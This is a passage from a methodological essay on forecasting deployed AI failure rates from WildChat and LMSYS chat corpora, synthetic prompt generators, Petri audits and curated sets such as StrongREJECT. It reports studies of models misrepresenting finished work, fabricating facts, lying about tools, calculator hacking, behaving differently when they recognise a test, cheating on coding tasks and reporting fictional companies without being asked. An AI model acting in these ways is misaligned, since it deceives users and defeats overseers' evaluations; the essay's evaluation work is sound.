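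Zheng and colleagues describe most LMSYS-Chat-1M users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. The largest group of topics is coding and software, and the corpus may contain questions copied from standard benchmarks. Test-like prompts could affect a model's behaviour as well as the topic mix, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues used a detector to tell real ChatGPT conversations from evaluations, and noticed that the real conversations it mistook for evaluations came largely from users who were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. An arena for testing chatbots presumably gets many more such prompts than ChatGPT does.

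The arena also shows how much the inputs can depend on the model. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one user message in 3% of the conversations with Vicuna-13B, 5% of those with GPT-4, and 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the gap. Visitors could choose their model, and people who wanted sexual content may have learned which one would write it. Sampling only the Vicuna-33B conversations gives a much more hostile reference distribution than sampling only the Vicuna-13B ones, although both sets came from the same website in the same five months.

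Every WildChat visitor knew that strangers might read the transcript. This could give the sample more embarrassing requests that carry no personal details and fewer requests about private matters such as a diagnosis or a debt. Both teams' privacy filters reduce the private material further. Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, web links and similar details but kept the conversations. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove whole conversations that contained personal information, which would take out some of the most personal uses.

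The prefixes also contain what the old models wrote. In April and May 2023, WildChat's chatbot turns were toxic more often than its user turns, and the pattern reversed after OpenAI updated its models in late June. A long conversation from that spring may therefore include replies that no current model would write. The old models' refusals also affected which conversations continued. Kireyev compared near-identical risky prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 model-and-corpus combinations with enough data, a refusal reduced the chance that the user wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. On risky subjects, the later turns in these corpora therefore over-represent conversations in which the old model answered.

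### The larger release and its robots

The WildChat team kept the service running and later released WildChat-4.8M, whose conversations run to July 2025. Fresher data should help a forecast, but the added data is uneven in quality. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found huge spikes in the daily number of conversations late in the period, and traced them to prompts that repeat the same template with new contents. They count a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations share its first 500 characters, and 39% of the dataset meets that definition.

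The most common template, with 200,698 conversations or 6.3% of the total, sets up a chatbot persona for a group chat in an online game. The second most common, at 4.6%, is a request for image prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Others extract named entities from financial text, sort job descriptions, or reformat lists of ingredients.

Templates can badly distort a failure rate. Suppose an evaluator draws 100,000 conversations from this dataset and the model fails on 1% of the replies to the game persona. That template alone adds about 63 failures, as many as the harassment category produced per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.4's live traffic. The evaluator would then report one bot's behaviour in one game as a property of ordinary chat.

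Hicke and Tomlinson dealt with the problem mainly by dropping all conversations from September 2024 onwards. Nine of the ten most common templates occur in spikes after that date. The Midjourney template is the exception, so filtering by date alone leaves many of its 145,547 conversations in the sample.

WildChat-4.8M also exists in two forms. Kireyev notes that the public release omits content that moderation tools flagged, and that researchers must request access to a fuller version that includes it. The reported sizes fit this account. Hicke and Tomlinson's counts add up to about 3.2 million conversations before any filtering, while another team that used WildChat-4.8M counted 4.74 million. If moderation explains the whole gap, the public version lacks about a third of the corpus, and that third would contain most of the disallowed content.

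The public version lacks most of the inputs needed to measure how often a model writes hateful or sexual material. A failure rate measured on it could be far too low, and the evaluator would see no sign of this in the data. For failures that arise on harmless requests, such as invented facts, the public version may work nearly as well as the full one.

### Beside other records of use

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat-4.8M with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They sampled about 12,000 Copilot users, sorted them by how many days they were active, and had GPT-4o-mini label the subject of each conversation. They applied the same labels to WildChat conversations from before September 2024. The table shows the percentage of conversations about some of these subjects. Low activity means 1 to 10 active days, and high activity means 26 or more.

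| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Health and medicine | 6.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Home and car | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat is skewed towards "power" users and does not represent typical use of AI. They compared it with Copilot using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For subjects, the divergence between WildChat and Copilot was 0.28 for low-activity Copilot users and 0.19 for high-activity ones. Based on the subject shares they published, about 32 of every 100 conversations with low-activity WildChat users would have to change subject to match the low-activity Copilot mix, and about 25 would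 have to change even to match the high-activity mix.

Copilot is an unusual basis for comparison because it belongs to a search engine. At the start of the study period, 62% of its tasks were simple fact look-ups, and some people used it just to reach a website. A corpus could differ a lot from Copilot traffic and still resemble ChatGPT traffic. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use found most interactions were practical guidance, information seeking or writing. WildChat's heavy share of text generation is therefore less surprising when compared with ChatGPT use than with Copilot use.

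Karnam and colleagues also made a comparison with ChatGPT itself. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users on Prolific, a site for paid research participants, who used their right under European data protection law to request their chat histories and then donated them. The donations contain about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. The users did not have these conversations for researchers to read, so the data largely avoids the observer effect that is a concern with WildChat.

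The donated conversations average 6.0 turns, against 1.7 in WildChat-4.8M. Part of that gap comes from recruitment, since donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million addresses met the same conditions, and a random 300 of those still averaged 2.6 turns, less than half the donors' figure. Their conversations lasted 0.4 hours on average, while the donors' lasted 16.6 hours, presumably because people return to an old ChatGPT thread days later. WildChat is therefore of little use for studying failures that need a long conversation to develop.

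The donors also used ChatGPT for more personal things. Health was their most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%. In Hicke and Tomlinson's labels, health accounts for 4.7% of conversations with low-activity WildChat users, and business and finance for 6.4%. The classifiers differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but one would expect it if people keep private matters out of transcripts they have agreed to publish. The donors are not typical users either. They are mostly young, 61% are men, and all were willing to share years of conversations for a few dollars.

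Karnam and colleagues report that nearly 95% of the IP addresses in WildChat-4.8M appear in only one conversation. This is compatible with Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that power users dominate, because their finding concerns the kind of task, and someone who visits once can still ask for what a heavy Copilot user would ask for. The count of one-time visitors is also probably too high, since one person can appear under several addresses, for instance after changing networks.

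### The check against ChatGPT traffic

These comparisons show that WildChat differs from ordinary use, but they don't show how much the difference matters for a failure rate. OpenAI's researchers could measure that directly because they had the private traffic. They resampled about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with the live ones. The results appear in the paper by Williams and colleagues and in a June 2026 blog post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*

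Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from WildChat had an average multiplicative error of 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for forecasts from recent ChatGPT logs. In most categories the average error was below 3x. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An average error of 2.44x is small enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 responses from one that happens once in 100,000, but too large to detect most changes between releases. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the live rate changed by less than 2.44x in 14 of the 20 categories. Based on the published rates, assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 would have given an average error of about 2.05x. So where a developer publishes live rates for its previous model, those rates are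 a serious alternative to a WildChat forecast. Most developers don't publish any, so outsiders usually don't have this option.

Comparisons between models should be less distorted than absolute rates, because every model receives the same WildChat inputs and so shares part of the error. Sheahan and Carroll tested this by ranking five models within each category, first by their failure rates in deployment and then by their rates on WildChat. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57 across 18 categories. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared on WildChat, at a rate similar to its rate in deployment.

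Sheahan and Carroll's other figures look worse at first. The correlation between WildChat rates and live rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the live rate. If WildChat gives 50 failures per 100,000 responses, the live rate should be between about 5 and 550 per 100,000.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different statistics. The average error is 2.44x and 95% of errors are under 11x, so both figures can be true of the same forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll also added two older models, OpenAI o3 and GPT-5, which they say is why some of their numbers differ slightly from the paper's. Their list of 19 categories adds biological risk to the paper's list of 20 and omits sexual content involving minors and statements that the model is being tested.

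The added models may matter more than "slightly." For misalignment categories (forms of dishonesty and evasion), the average error is 2.5x in the paper and 3.6x in the blog post. If the categories matched and each model counted equally, o3 and GPT-5 would need an average error of about 5x to produce that increase. Both are older than the other three models, so their traffic was closer in time to WildChat. The age of the data therefore can't be the only source of error.

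In the blog post, Sheahan and Carroll also separate out six categories they consider most relevant to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps: misrepresenting finished work, promising work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that the raw multiplicative errors for these six are about 37 times those for the remaining categories.

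The factor of 37 is hard to reconcile with the 3.6x average, which covers eight misalignment categories including these six. The two figures must be different kinds of average. If 95% of forecasts fall within 11x, only about five of the 95 combinations of model and category can lie outside that range. A few very large ratios could still dominate a plain average, and they arise easily when WildChat produces almost no cases of a failure that is common in live traffic. The evidence supports the claim that WildChat forecasts these categories much less well, but the factor of 37 doesn't reliably show how much worse a typical forecast will be.

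The weakness matters because these failures are common. In GPT-5.4's live traffic, the six categories account for about three quarters of what the graders flagged, based on the sum of the rates in all 20 categories. WildChat works best on the disallowed content that makes up much of the rest.

### What an outsider lacks

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning (its chain of thought). To imitate this, the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader and showed it only the tool calls and the final reply. In the paper, the average error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5x to 3.1x, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). In the blog post, it rose from 3.6x to 4.0x.

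The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, a much larger loss than the average. This makes sense because a grader must know that the model was unsure before it can catch the model hiding it. Fabricated facts pose a similar problem because OpenAI defines the category as information that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. A grader without the reasoning can find false statements, but it can't tell a lie from a mistake. An outsider should therefore rename the category, for example to "false statements", and shouldn't compare its rate with OpenAI's figure.

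Even with the reasoning hidden, the test was easier than an outsider's situation. The researchers ran the models with all of ChatGPT's safety systems, so both rates describe the deployed product, and they used the same graders for the WildChat replies and the live ones. An outsider who calls the model through a developer interface has neither the safety systems nor OpenAI's graders, and must write new graders from published descriptions. The 3.1x and 4.0x figures are best read as what an outsider could hope for with access to both.

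### How far the validation reaches

On a positive reading, public data preserve a good deal of information about which failures are common and which are rare. Sheahan and Carroll saw little reason to expect this beforehand, because the conversations are old and the people in them unusual. Before this test, it was not known that an auditor with no access to private data could forecast the order of magnitude of many chat failure rates.

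The test covers only OpenAI's models, though, and WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts OpenAI's models better than other companies'. It could for two reasons. First, people who sought out free access to ChatGPT may resemble ChatGPT's later customers more than they resemble another company's. Second, in a conversation with several turns, an OpenAI model wrote the earlier replies, and a newer OpenAI model may continue from them more naturally than a rival's model would. The second effect should be modest, since about 59% of the original WildChat conversations have only one turn, which leaves no earlier reply once the evaluator removes the last one.

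Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. The ranking largely agreed with one from Petri, a tool that generates synthetic audits. But no one has compared it with live traffic at the other three developers, so it only shows how the models compare on WildChat prompts. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models, although switching to a judge based on o3, also from OpenAI, barely changed the order.

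The validation also applies to the original WildChat, which Sheahan and Carroll describe as a million conversations ending in May 2024. Neither document tests WildChat-4.8M. The older corpus has a known error, while the newer one has an unknown error and many more templates, so for now the older corpus is the safer choice for a headline rate. Running both would take little effort, and a large gap between the rates would be a warning that the forecast depends on the corpus.

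### Preparing a sample

The evaluator should first decide which distribution the sample is meant to approximate, because the right filters depend on it. For example, templated prompts are noise in a forecast for a consumer chat product, but they may be what a company needs if it plans to run a model over thousands of job descriptions.

Hicke and Tomlinson's template rule is a sensible default, but the evaluator has to apply it to the whole corpus before drawing the sample. A template that occurs 100 times among 3.2 million conversations will occur about three times in a sample of 100,000, which is too few to notice. The rule also misses repeated prompts shorter than 500 characters. The evaluator can catch these by looking for exact duplicates of the opening message, or by comparing numerical representations of the prompts to find near-duplicates.

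Deleting every duplicate understates how common some questions are, for example when 300 people ask for the same recipe. In WildChat, the hashed addresses help separate popular questions from scripts, since one address that sends the same text 5,000 times is almost certainly automated. Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses with more than 161 conversations and those that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages. This affected 0.17% of addresses but 21% of conversations. No such check is possible in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where scripts are suspected of producing at least two of the topic clusters. There, the best an evaluator can do is compute the rate with and without the duplicates.

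Template filters can also remove jailbreak attempts, because people often copy these prompts word for word from the internet. One such prompt, which 211 WildChat users sent 3,903 times, is far longer than 500 characters, so the template rule would delete most of those conversations along with the automated traffic. That would lower the share of harmful queries and therefore the failure rate. A reasonable precaution is to run a moderation tool over the inputs before and after filtering and report the share flagged each time. Anyone measuring disallowed content should also use the version of the corpus that keeps flagged conversations.

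Bare greetings affect the failure rate much less than templates do. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, 3% of conversations were a single message that only greeted the model. If the model never fails on those, removing them raises the failure rate by about 3%. Suppose instead that 39% of a sample is templated and fails 5 times per 100,000, while the rest fails 50 times. The combined rate is 0.39 × 5 + 0.61 × 50, or about 32 per 100,000, and removing the templates raises it to 50.

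Templates also weaken a result of zero failures. If the model never fails on 100,000 sampled conversations but 39,000 of them are templated, the upper limit on its failure rate for ordinary conversations is based on only the other 61,000, which raises it from 3 per 100,000 to about 5.

An evaluator must also choose whether to sample conversations or user turns. Conversations of more than ten turns make up 3.7% of the original corpus, and about the same share of the sample that OpenAI's researchers drew by conversation. If they had sampled user turns, these long conversations would have supplied at least 16% of the sample. An evaluator who wants to match a rate measured per response should sample turns.

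Researchers who publish a failure rate should name the corpus and version, say whether flagged conversations were included, and give the dates covered, the filters and the sampling unit. A table should show the number of conversations left after each filter, and the language mix, average length, harmful share and failure rate before and after filtering. If filtering raises the rate from 32 to 50 per 100,000, readers need to know that about a third of the final figure depends on a decision about what counts as a real conversation.

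## Using synthetic prompt generators

Logs and public corpora record what people have already typed, so neither helps much with a product that has no users yet or a situation that nobody has met. An evaluator can produce inputs for those cases with a synthetic prompt generator. Some generators follow explicit rules, so anyone can calculate the probability of any input they produce. Others are language models instructed to write prompts. Their distribution is implicit and changes with the instruction, the generating model and its settings.

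### Generators with known probabilities

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined eight input distributions by rule. For each one they fixed a length k and a table of probabilities for every position, then drew each token (a word or piece of a word) independently. The probability of a whole input is the product of its parts:

D(x) = D₁(x₁) · D₂(x₂) · … · D_k(x_k)

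Wu and Hilton used eight synthetic distributions to study how often a very small language model would choose one particular token as its next word. The model always picked its most likely token, so p(x), the probability of choosing the particular token on input x, was either 0 or 1 for every input. One distribution produces hexadecimal characters, one produces English words in no sensible order, and one does the same in Spanish. Three produce fragments of Python code. Another opens with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in capital letters and punctuation, and the last imitates a pattern exercise like "A for American".

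With a known distribution, an evaluator can draw as many fresh inputs from it as the budget allows. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution through each model to get reference values for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so the rarest reference values are rough.

Known probabilities also allow an evaluator to search for failures without losing track of how common they are. The evaluator samples from a second distribution Q, which favours inputs likely to cause the failure, and corrects each result:

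R(D) = average over x drawn from Q of [ D(x) / Q(x) ] · p(x)

If Q produces an input 1,000 times as often as D does, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. This correction, called an importance weight, requires the value of D(x). In one of Wu and Hilton's methods, Q raises the probability of tokens that make the model more likely to output the target word. With 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to detect most of the target outputs, their search methods gave better estimates than plain sampling. A search that never finds a failing input still gives an estimate of zero, however common such inputs are.

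Despite these benefits, the prompts are unrealistic, since users don't send an assistant random Spanish word fragments. Templates are a compromise between realism and control. A template with 40 occupations, 25 tasks and 4 moods yields 4,000 prompts, and the evaluator can assign a probability to each. These prompts make sense, but they all share the template's sentence structure.

### When a language model writes the prompts

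A language model can produce more natural wording. It also assigns a probability to everything it writes, so an evaluator with an open model could in principle calculate D(x) for a single prompt. In practice the calculation soon becomes unmanageable, because evaluators ask for prompts in lists, where each prompt depends on the ones before it, discard duplicates, and request rewrites. The same prompt can then arise in many ways, and D(x) is the sum of their probabilities.

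Small changes to the generator can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose a generator opens its prompts in one of three ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the tested model fails only on prompts with the rarest opening. The generator's temperature setting controls how strongly it favours its most likely choices. If the opening is a single choice, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The measured failure rate then falls to about a fifth of what it was, even though the tested model and the evaluator's instruction haven't changed.

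An evaluator can keep part of the distribution explicit by drawing the occupation, task and mood from a table and asking a language model only for the wording. The evaluator then knows each task's share of the prompts and can change it when better information about users arrives, but the distribution of wordings stays implicit.

### The same question in 25 wordings

Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of their 313 harmful questions. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four, all related to biosecurity, which left 309 questions and 7,725 paraphrases. The researchers asked for ordinary paraphrases, without any attempt to trick the model under test, but the query-level failure probability still often differed by several orders of magnitude between the original wording and a paraphrase.

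They estimated these probabilities with the same kind of correction as Wu and Hilton, but applied it to responses instead of inputs. They altered each model's internal activations to make it more willing to cause harm, sampled responses from the altered version, and reweighted them by how likely the original model was to write them. On the original questions, the estimates from 1,000 such samples generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Ordinary sampling cannot confirm the smallest values, some of which are below one in a billion, so the exact size of the largest jumps is uncertain.

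The upper end is better supported. For 100 of the questions, the researchers drew 100 ordinary responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate:

| Model | Questions with a harmful response, original wording | Same questions, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The right-hand column covers only the worst of 25 rewrites, but one bad rewrite can add more to an average failure rate than all the others combined. Suppose 24 rewrites of a question each fail once in a million responses and one fails 28% of the time. The average is about 1.1%, but a generator that never produces the bad rewrite would give an average of one in a million.

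A generator can easily miss dangerous wordings. If they make up 4% of its output and the draws are independent, a set of 25 contains none of them 36% of the time. But draws within a list are not independent, because a model writing its twentieth paraphrase has the previous 19 in its context.

The generator's habits of phrasing are part of the reference distribution. The rewrites that Angell and colleagues print are tidy, correctly spelled English. Real users also make typing errors, paste in half an email, add a life story or switch languages halfway through. Some of the rewrites changed the meaning as well as the style. One original question about disputing a card payment admitted that the aim was to trick the shop, and the printed rewrite omits that admission. A model that answers the rewrite may be responding to a slightly more innocent request.

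Angell and colleagues also tested whether estimates from some queries predict the worst case among others. They split the 7,725 rewrites at random, used 30% as an evaluation set, and forecast the chance that at least one of n unseen queries would exceed a given failure probability. The forecasts were close. But if they split by individual rewrite, as their description suggests, almost every question had rewrites in both parts. In that case, the result supports forecasts for the same generator's new wordings of those questions, but gives much less support for forecasts about new questions or queries written by people. The researchers say that a model of the harmless prompts users actually send would be an extremely valuable extension.

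### How simulated users differ from real ones

Single prompts test only the first reply. To cover longer conversations, evaluators have a language model play the user and respond to the tested model. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) compared such simulators with the people in WildChat, using only conversations with more than one turn.

For some of their simulators, the researchers gave an ordinary language model a written description of the user to play. The description could be a cognitive profile (how well the user understands computers, for example), a persona with a goal, or a summary of a real conversation. They also fine-tuned a model on real users' messages without giving it any description.

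| Who writes the user's messages | Turns per conversation | Words per turn | Conversations with highly detailed requests | Conversations with step-by-step refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.31 | 113 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| Model given a cognitive profile | 6.45 | 88 | 28.4% | 19.2% |
| Model given a persona and goal | 7.85 | 75 | 38.5% | 18.5% |
| Model given a scenario | 8.62 | 68 | 41.2% | 17.8% |
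| Model given a scenario and a length limit | 4.45 | 92 | 38.2% | 19.5% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users | 3.55 | 86 | 11.3% | 32.3% |

Without a length limit, the simulated conversations ran 1.5 to 2 times as long as the real ones. If a model fails on one response in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in a conversation of average length is about 0.43% with real people and 0.86% with the scenario simulator. The simulator doubles the failure rate per conversation even though the model is equally reliable at each turn.

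A length limit corrects the number of turns and almost nothing else. The simulated user still puts all the requirements in the first request, while real people more often begin vaguely and adjust as they go. Suppose a model invents facts in 2% of conversations that start with a vague request and 0.5% of those that start with a detailed one. It would fail in about 1.8% of conversations with the real mix of requests but about 1.4% with the length-limited simulator's mix, so the simulator would underestimate the failure rate by almost a quarter.

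Simulated users are also more agreeable. Real people complained in 4.1% of conversations and were playful in 7.0%, while the prompted simulators did each in about 2%. A simulator could therefore be a poor test of how a model behaves under pressure from an annoyed customer.

WildChat's conversations are short compared with the donated ChatGPT histories, so a simulator whose conversations are too long for WildChat may be about right for other users. The differences in behaviour are therefore stronger evidence than the difference in turn count. The researchers also replaced the original assistant with a model they had trained on WildChat's replies, and this model may have kept some conversations going longer than the original would have.

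Fine-tuning a simulator on real messages brings the share of detailed requests very close to the human figure, but it makes conversations too short. If the training data include labels for how each conversation ended, the simulator also learns the mistakes of the service that produced the data as if they were traits of its users. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the example of a recommendation service with two products. Customers buy one product 80% of the time when the service suggests it, and the other 20% of the time. The old service suggested each equally often, so half of its customers bought something. A new service that always suggests the more popular product would sell to 80% of real customers, but a simulator trained on the outcome labels would still buy only half the time.

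They showed the same effect with shopping assistants that sell shoes. When they told a simulator that the user "ends frustrated", it became frustrated in 75% to 78% of conversations with every assistant they tried, compared with 8% to 13% for real people. When they instead described a user with little patience, frustration depended on the assistant, ranging from 9.8% with a sympathetic one to 38.6% with a dry, long-winded one. An evaluator should therefore describe what the user is like before the conversation starts and leave the ending open.

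### How Petri builds a scenario

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that simulates the tested model's surroundings as well as the user. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each audit starts from a seed instruction, a short plain-English description of the situation to create (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). One seed has the auditor play a patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them through a drip. Another sets up a financial adviser whose files show that the firm will soon push risky investments on every client.

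A language model called the auditor carries out the seed's instructions. It can write the tested model's system prompt, make up tools, and supply the results when the tested model uses them. It also sends the user's messages and adapts them to the replies. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll back the conversation and try another. A grader called the judge then scores the transcript on a list of dimensions, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse. Petri's original release had 36 dimensions and 111 seeds.

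Version 2.0 followed in January 2026 with 70 new seeds, revised versions of old ones, and a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves for realism and sends implausible ones back for rewriting before the tested model sees them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, dates the release of Petri 3.0 to May 2026. At the same time, Anthropic transferred development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, which reached version 3.0.9 that month. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for this version, puts the number of built-in seeds at more than 170.

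Petri 3.0 separates the auditor from the tested model so that researchers can adjust each one independently. An add-on called Dish replaces the invented system prompt and tools with those of a real coding agent. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the auditor still designs the scenario and leads the conversation. Version 3.0 also connects to Bloom, which is designed to measure how often and how severely one chosen behaviour appears (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Bloom generates its own scenarios, so the frequencies it measures also depend on the generator.

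### Why a Petri score depends on the seeds

An average over Petri's transcripts depends heavily on which seeds are in the list, even if the model's behavior in any given scenario stays the same. Suppose 20 of the original 111 seeds give a model a reason to lie to the user, and it lies in half of them. It then lies in 10 of 111 transcripts, or 9%. If none of the 70 additional seeds gives it a reason to lie, the rate falls to 10 of 181, or 5.5%. If all 70 do and it lies in half of those too, the rate rises to 45 of 181, or 25%.

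Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) calls the frequency of seeds that could elicit a given behaviour "largely arbitrary" and recommends reading the scores in relative terms. The way people write seeds also pushes scores upwards. Anthropic advises seed writers to try drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave readily, and to drop those that seem unlikely to be informative. This is sensible for finding problems, but the remaining seeds over-represent situations in which some model has already failed.

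Rollback has a similar effect. Suppose each approach to a request succeeds 5% of the time, independently, and the auditor tries five. The model complies at least once in 23% of transcripts. If the judge counts any such transcript as a failure, the score depends on how many approaches the auditor tries as well as on the model's weakness. The auditor also reacts to each reply, so two models that start from the same seed receive different inputs.

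The way the auditor writes its prompts can change what a test measures. In early tests of whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked leading questions about whether any authorities should know. Anthropic noticed that these questions had turned a test of independent action into a test of following instructions. It changed the auditor's guidance, which partly fixed the problem.

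Better realism doesn't remove the dependence on seeds. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The average score on their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but how often models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about those audits, since the artificial setting apparently didn't cause the result. But realism scores don't measure how often a scenario arises, and a believable one may arise only once in ten million conversations.

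### The agreement between Petri and WildChat

Petri's invented crises and WildChat's everyday questions rank models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll found 11 models that had both a score from their WildChat exercise and a published Petri score. The Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings and equals 1 when they match exactly, was 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order on both tests.

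The researchers offer two explanations for why the WildChat and Petri rankings agree, and don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to the serious situations Petri creates. If so, inexpensive tests on ordinary conversations would be informative about rare, high-stakes failures. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts, complying too readily or handling uncertainty badly. The rankings would then agree because both measure general quality, and neither would be very informative about sabotage or deception under pressure.

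Ranking the models separately on each of Petri's dimensions would help to distinguish these accounts. If the models' order on WildChat also predicted their order on undermining human oversight, that would support the first explanation. The models' ages could also account for some of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll saw a similar trend over time on both tests, and if newer models do better on almost any safety test, two tests will agree about models from different generations even if the tests have little else in common. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter check.

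Even if audits and WildChat prompts ranked models identically, the audit failure rates could not be used as WildChat failure rates. Suppose three models fail on 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of WildChat prompts, and in 5%, 20% and 60% of audit scenarios. The order is the same, but the audit rates are 50, 100 and 150 times the WildChat rates. If a fourth model failed in 30% of audits, an evaluator could place it between the second and third, but could not work out how often it fails on WildChat. The units also differ, because Petri's published scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, while the WildChat figures are the share of replies with any problem.

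Agreement between two proxies does not show that either one predicts deployment. Rankings of OpenAI models based on WildChat had an average correlation of only 0.57 with live rates, although that comparison was stricter because it covered fewer, more similar models and ranked them separately for each type of failure. Anthropic itself calls evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

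### When a generator is the right choice

A generator is the best option when usage logs can't contain the inputs that matter, for example because the model has a new tool that the logged model lacked or because the product is the company's first. It also suits situations too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as an agent discovering that its operator is committing fraud.

Generators are also good at varying one detail while keeping the rest of a scenario similar. Anthropic used Petri to place models inside fictional companies whose files contained evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. This suggested that the models were responding partly to the story's structure. Real logs would be very unlikely to contain enough matching cases to show this pattern.

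Like resampling from the moment before a failure, testing on synthetic prompts gives a conditional rate, the probability of failure given that the situation arises. It doesn't measure how often the situation arises. If an agent acts badly in 8% of generated fraud scenarios, and real agents meet such a scenario once in 10,000 tasks, the forecast is 8 failures per million tasks. If they meet one once in a million tasks, the forecast is 0.08 failures per million. An evaluator who can't defend an estimate of that frequency should report the 8% alone and state the condition.

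An evaluator who has logs from an existing product can check the generator by having it imitate that product's users, then comparing conversation length, the share of detailed requests and the failure rate with those in the logs. If the failure rate on the generated prompts is off by a factor of five, the generator is unlikely to do better on an unfamiliar product. Without logs, the evaluator can at least re-estimate the failure rate with another generating model and a reworded instruction. If the rate moves from 0.2% to 3%, reporting that range is more honest than reporting either figure.

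### What to publish

A rate from a generator is hard to interpret unless readers can reconstruct where the inputs came from. Angell and colleagues set a good example for a simple generator. They print the full instruction, name the model, and give its temperature and other sampling settings, along with the number of questions it refused. For a tool like Petri, the list should also include:

- the seeds, with the version of the tool and any edits to its defaults
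- the auditor and judge models, and the limits on turns and rollbacks
- the instructions for any simulated user
- every filter, with the number of prompts it rejected or sent back for rewriting

Filters need care because they change the distribution of generated prompts. If a filter keeps a prompt x with probability a(x), the remaining prompts follow a distribution proportional to D(x) · a(x). Grok-3's refusals removed only four of 313 questions (about 1.3%), but all four concerned biosecurity, so the remaining set contains fewer questions on a subject that many evaluators care about most. Petri's realism check also had a drawback. After the changes in version 2.0, several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the likely reason was that the opportunities had become subtler and the models often missed them. A reader who saw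 only the lower score could mistake it for better behaviour.

Evaluators should also publish the generated prompts, or share them privately with other researchers when they are too dangerous to release, because the original instruction may not reproduce the same distribution once a company updates or withdraws the model that generated them. They should report the number of distinct seeds alongside the number of transcripts, since repeated runs of one seed are not independent draws. For example, Petri 2.0's 1,086 scores per model come from only 181 seeds, each run with two auditors and scored by three judges.

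## Using curated prompt sets

A curated prompt set is a fixed list of inputs. Researchers choose inputs that request something harmful, are hard to answer well, or once made a model fail. Every model receives the same text, whereas a tool like Petri writes a new conversation on each run. Researchers usually don't design these sets to imitate ordinary traffic, so the reference distribution of the failure rate is the list itself.

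### How a prompt gets onto the list

StrongREJECT is a public set for testing jailbreaks. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared the usage policies of five companies and chose six kinds of content that all of them prohibit: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. The set has 313 prompts, with at least 50 in each category. The researchers wrote or generated 221 of them and took the other 92 from seven earlier sources, which they filtered in five steps:

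1. They dropped whole categories, such as lobbying, that models almost always answered.
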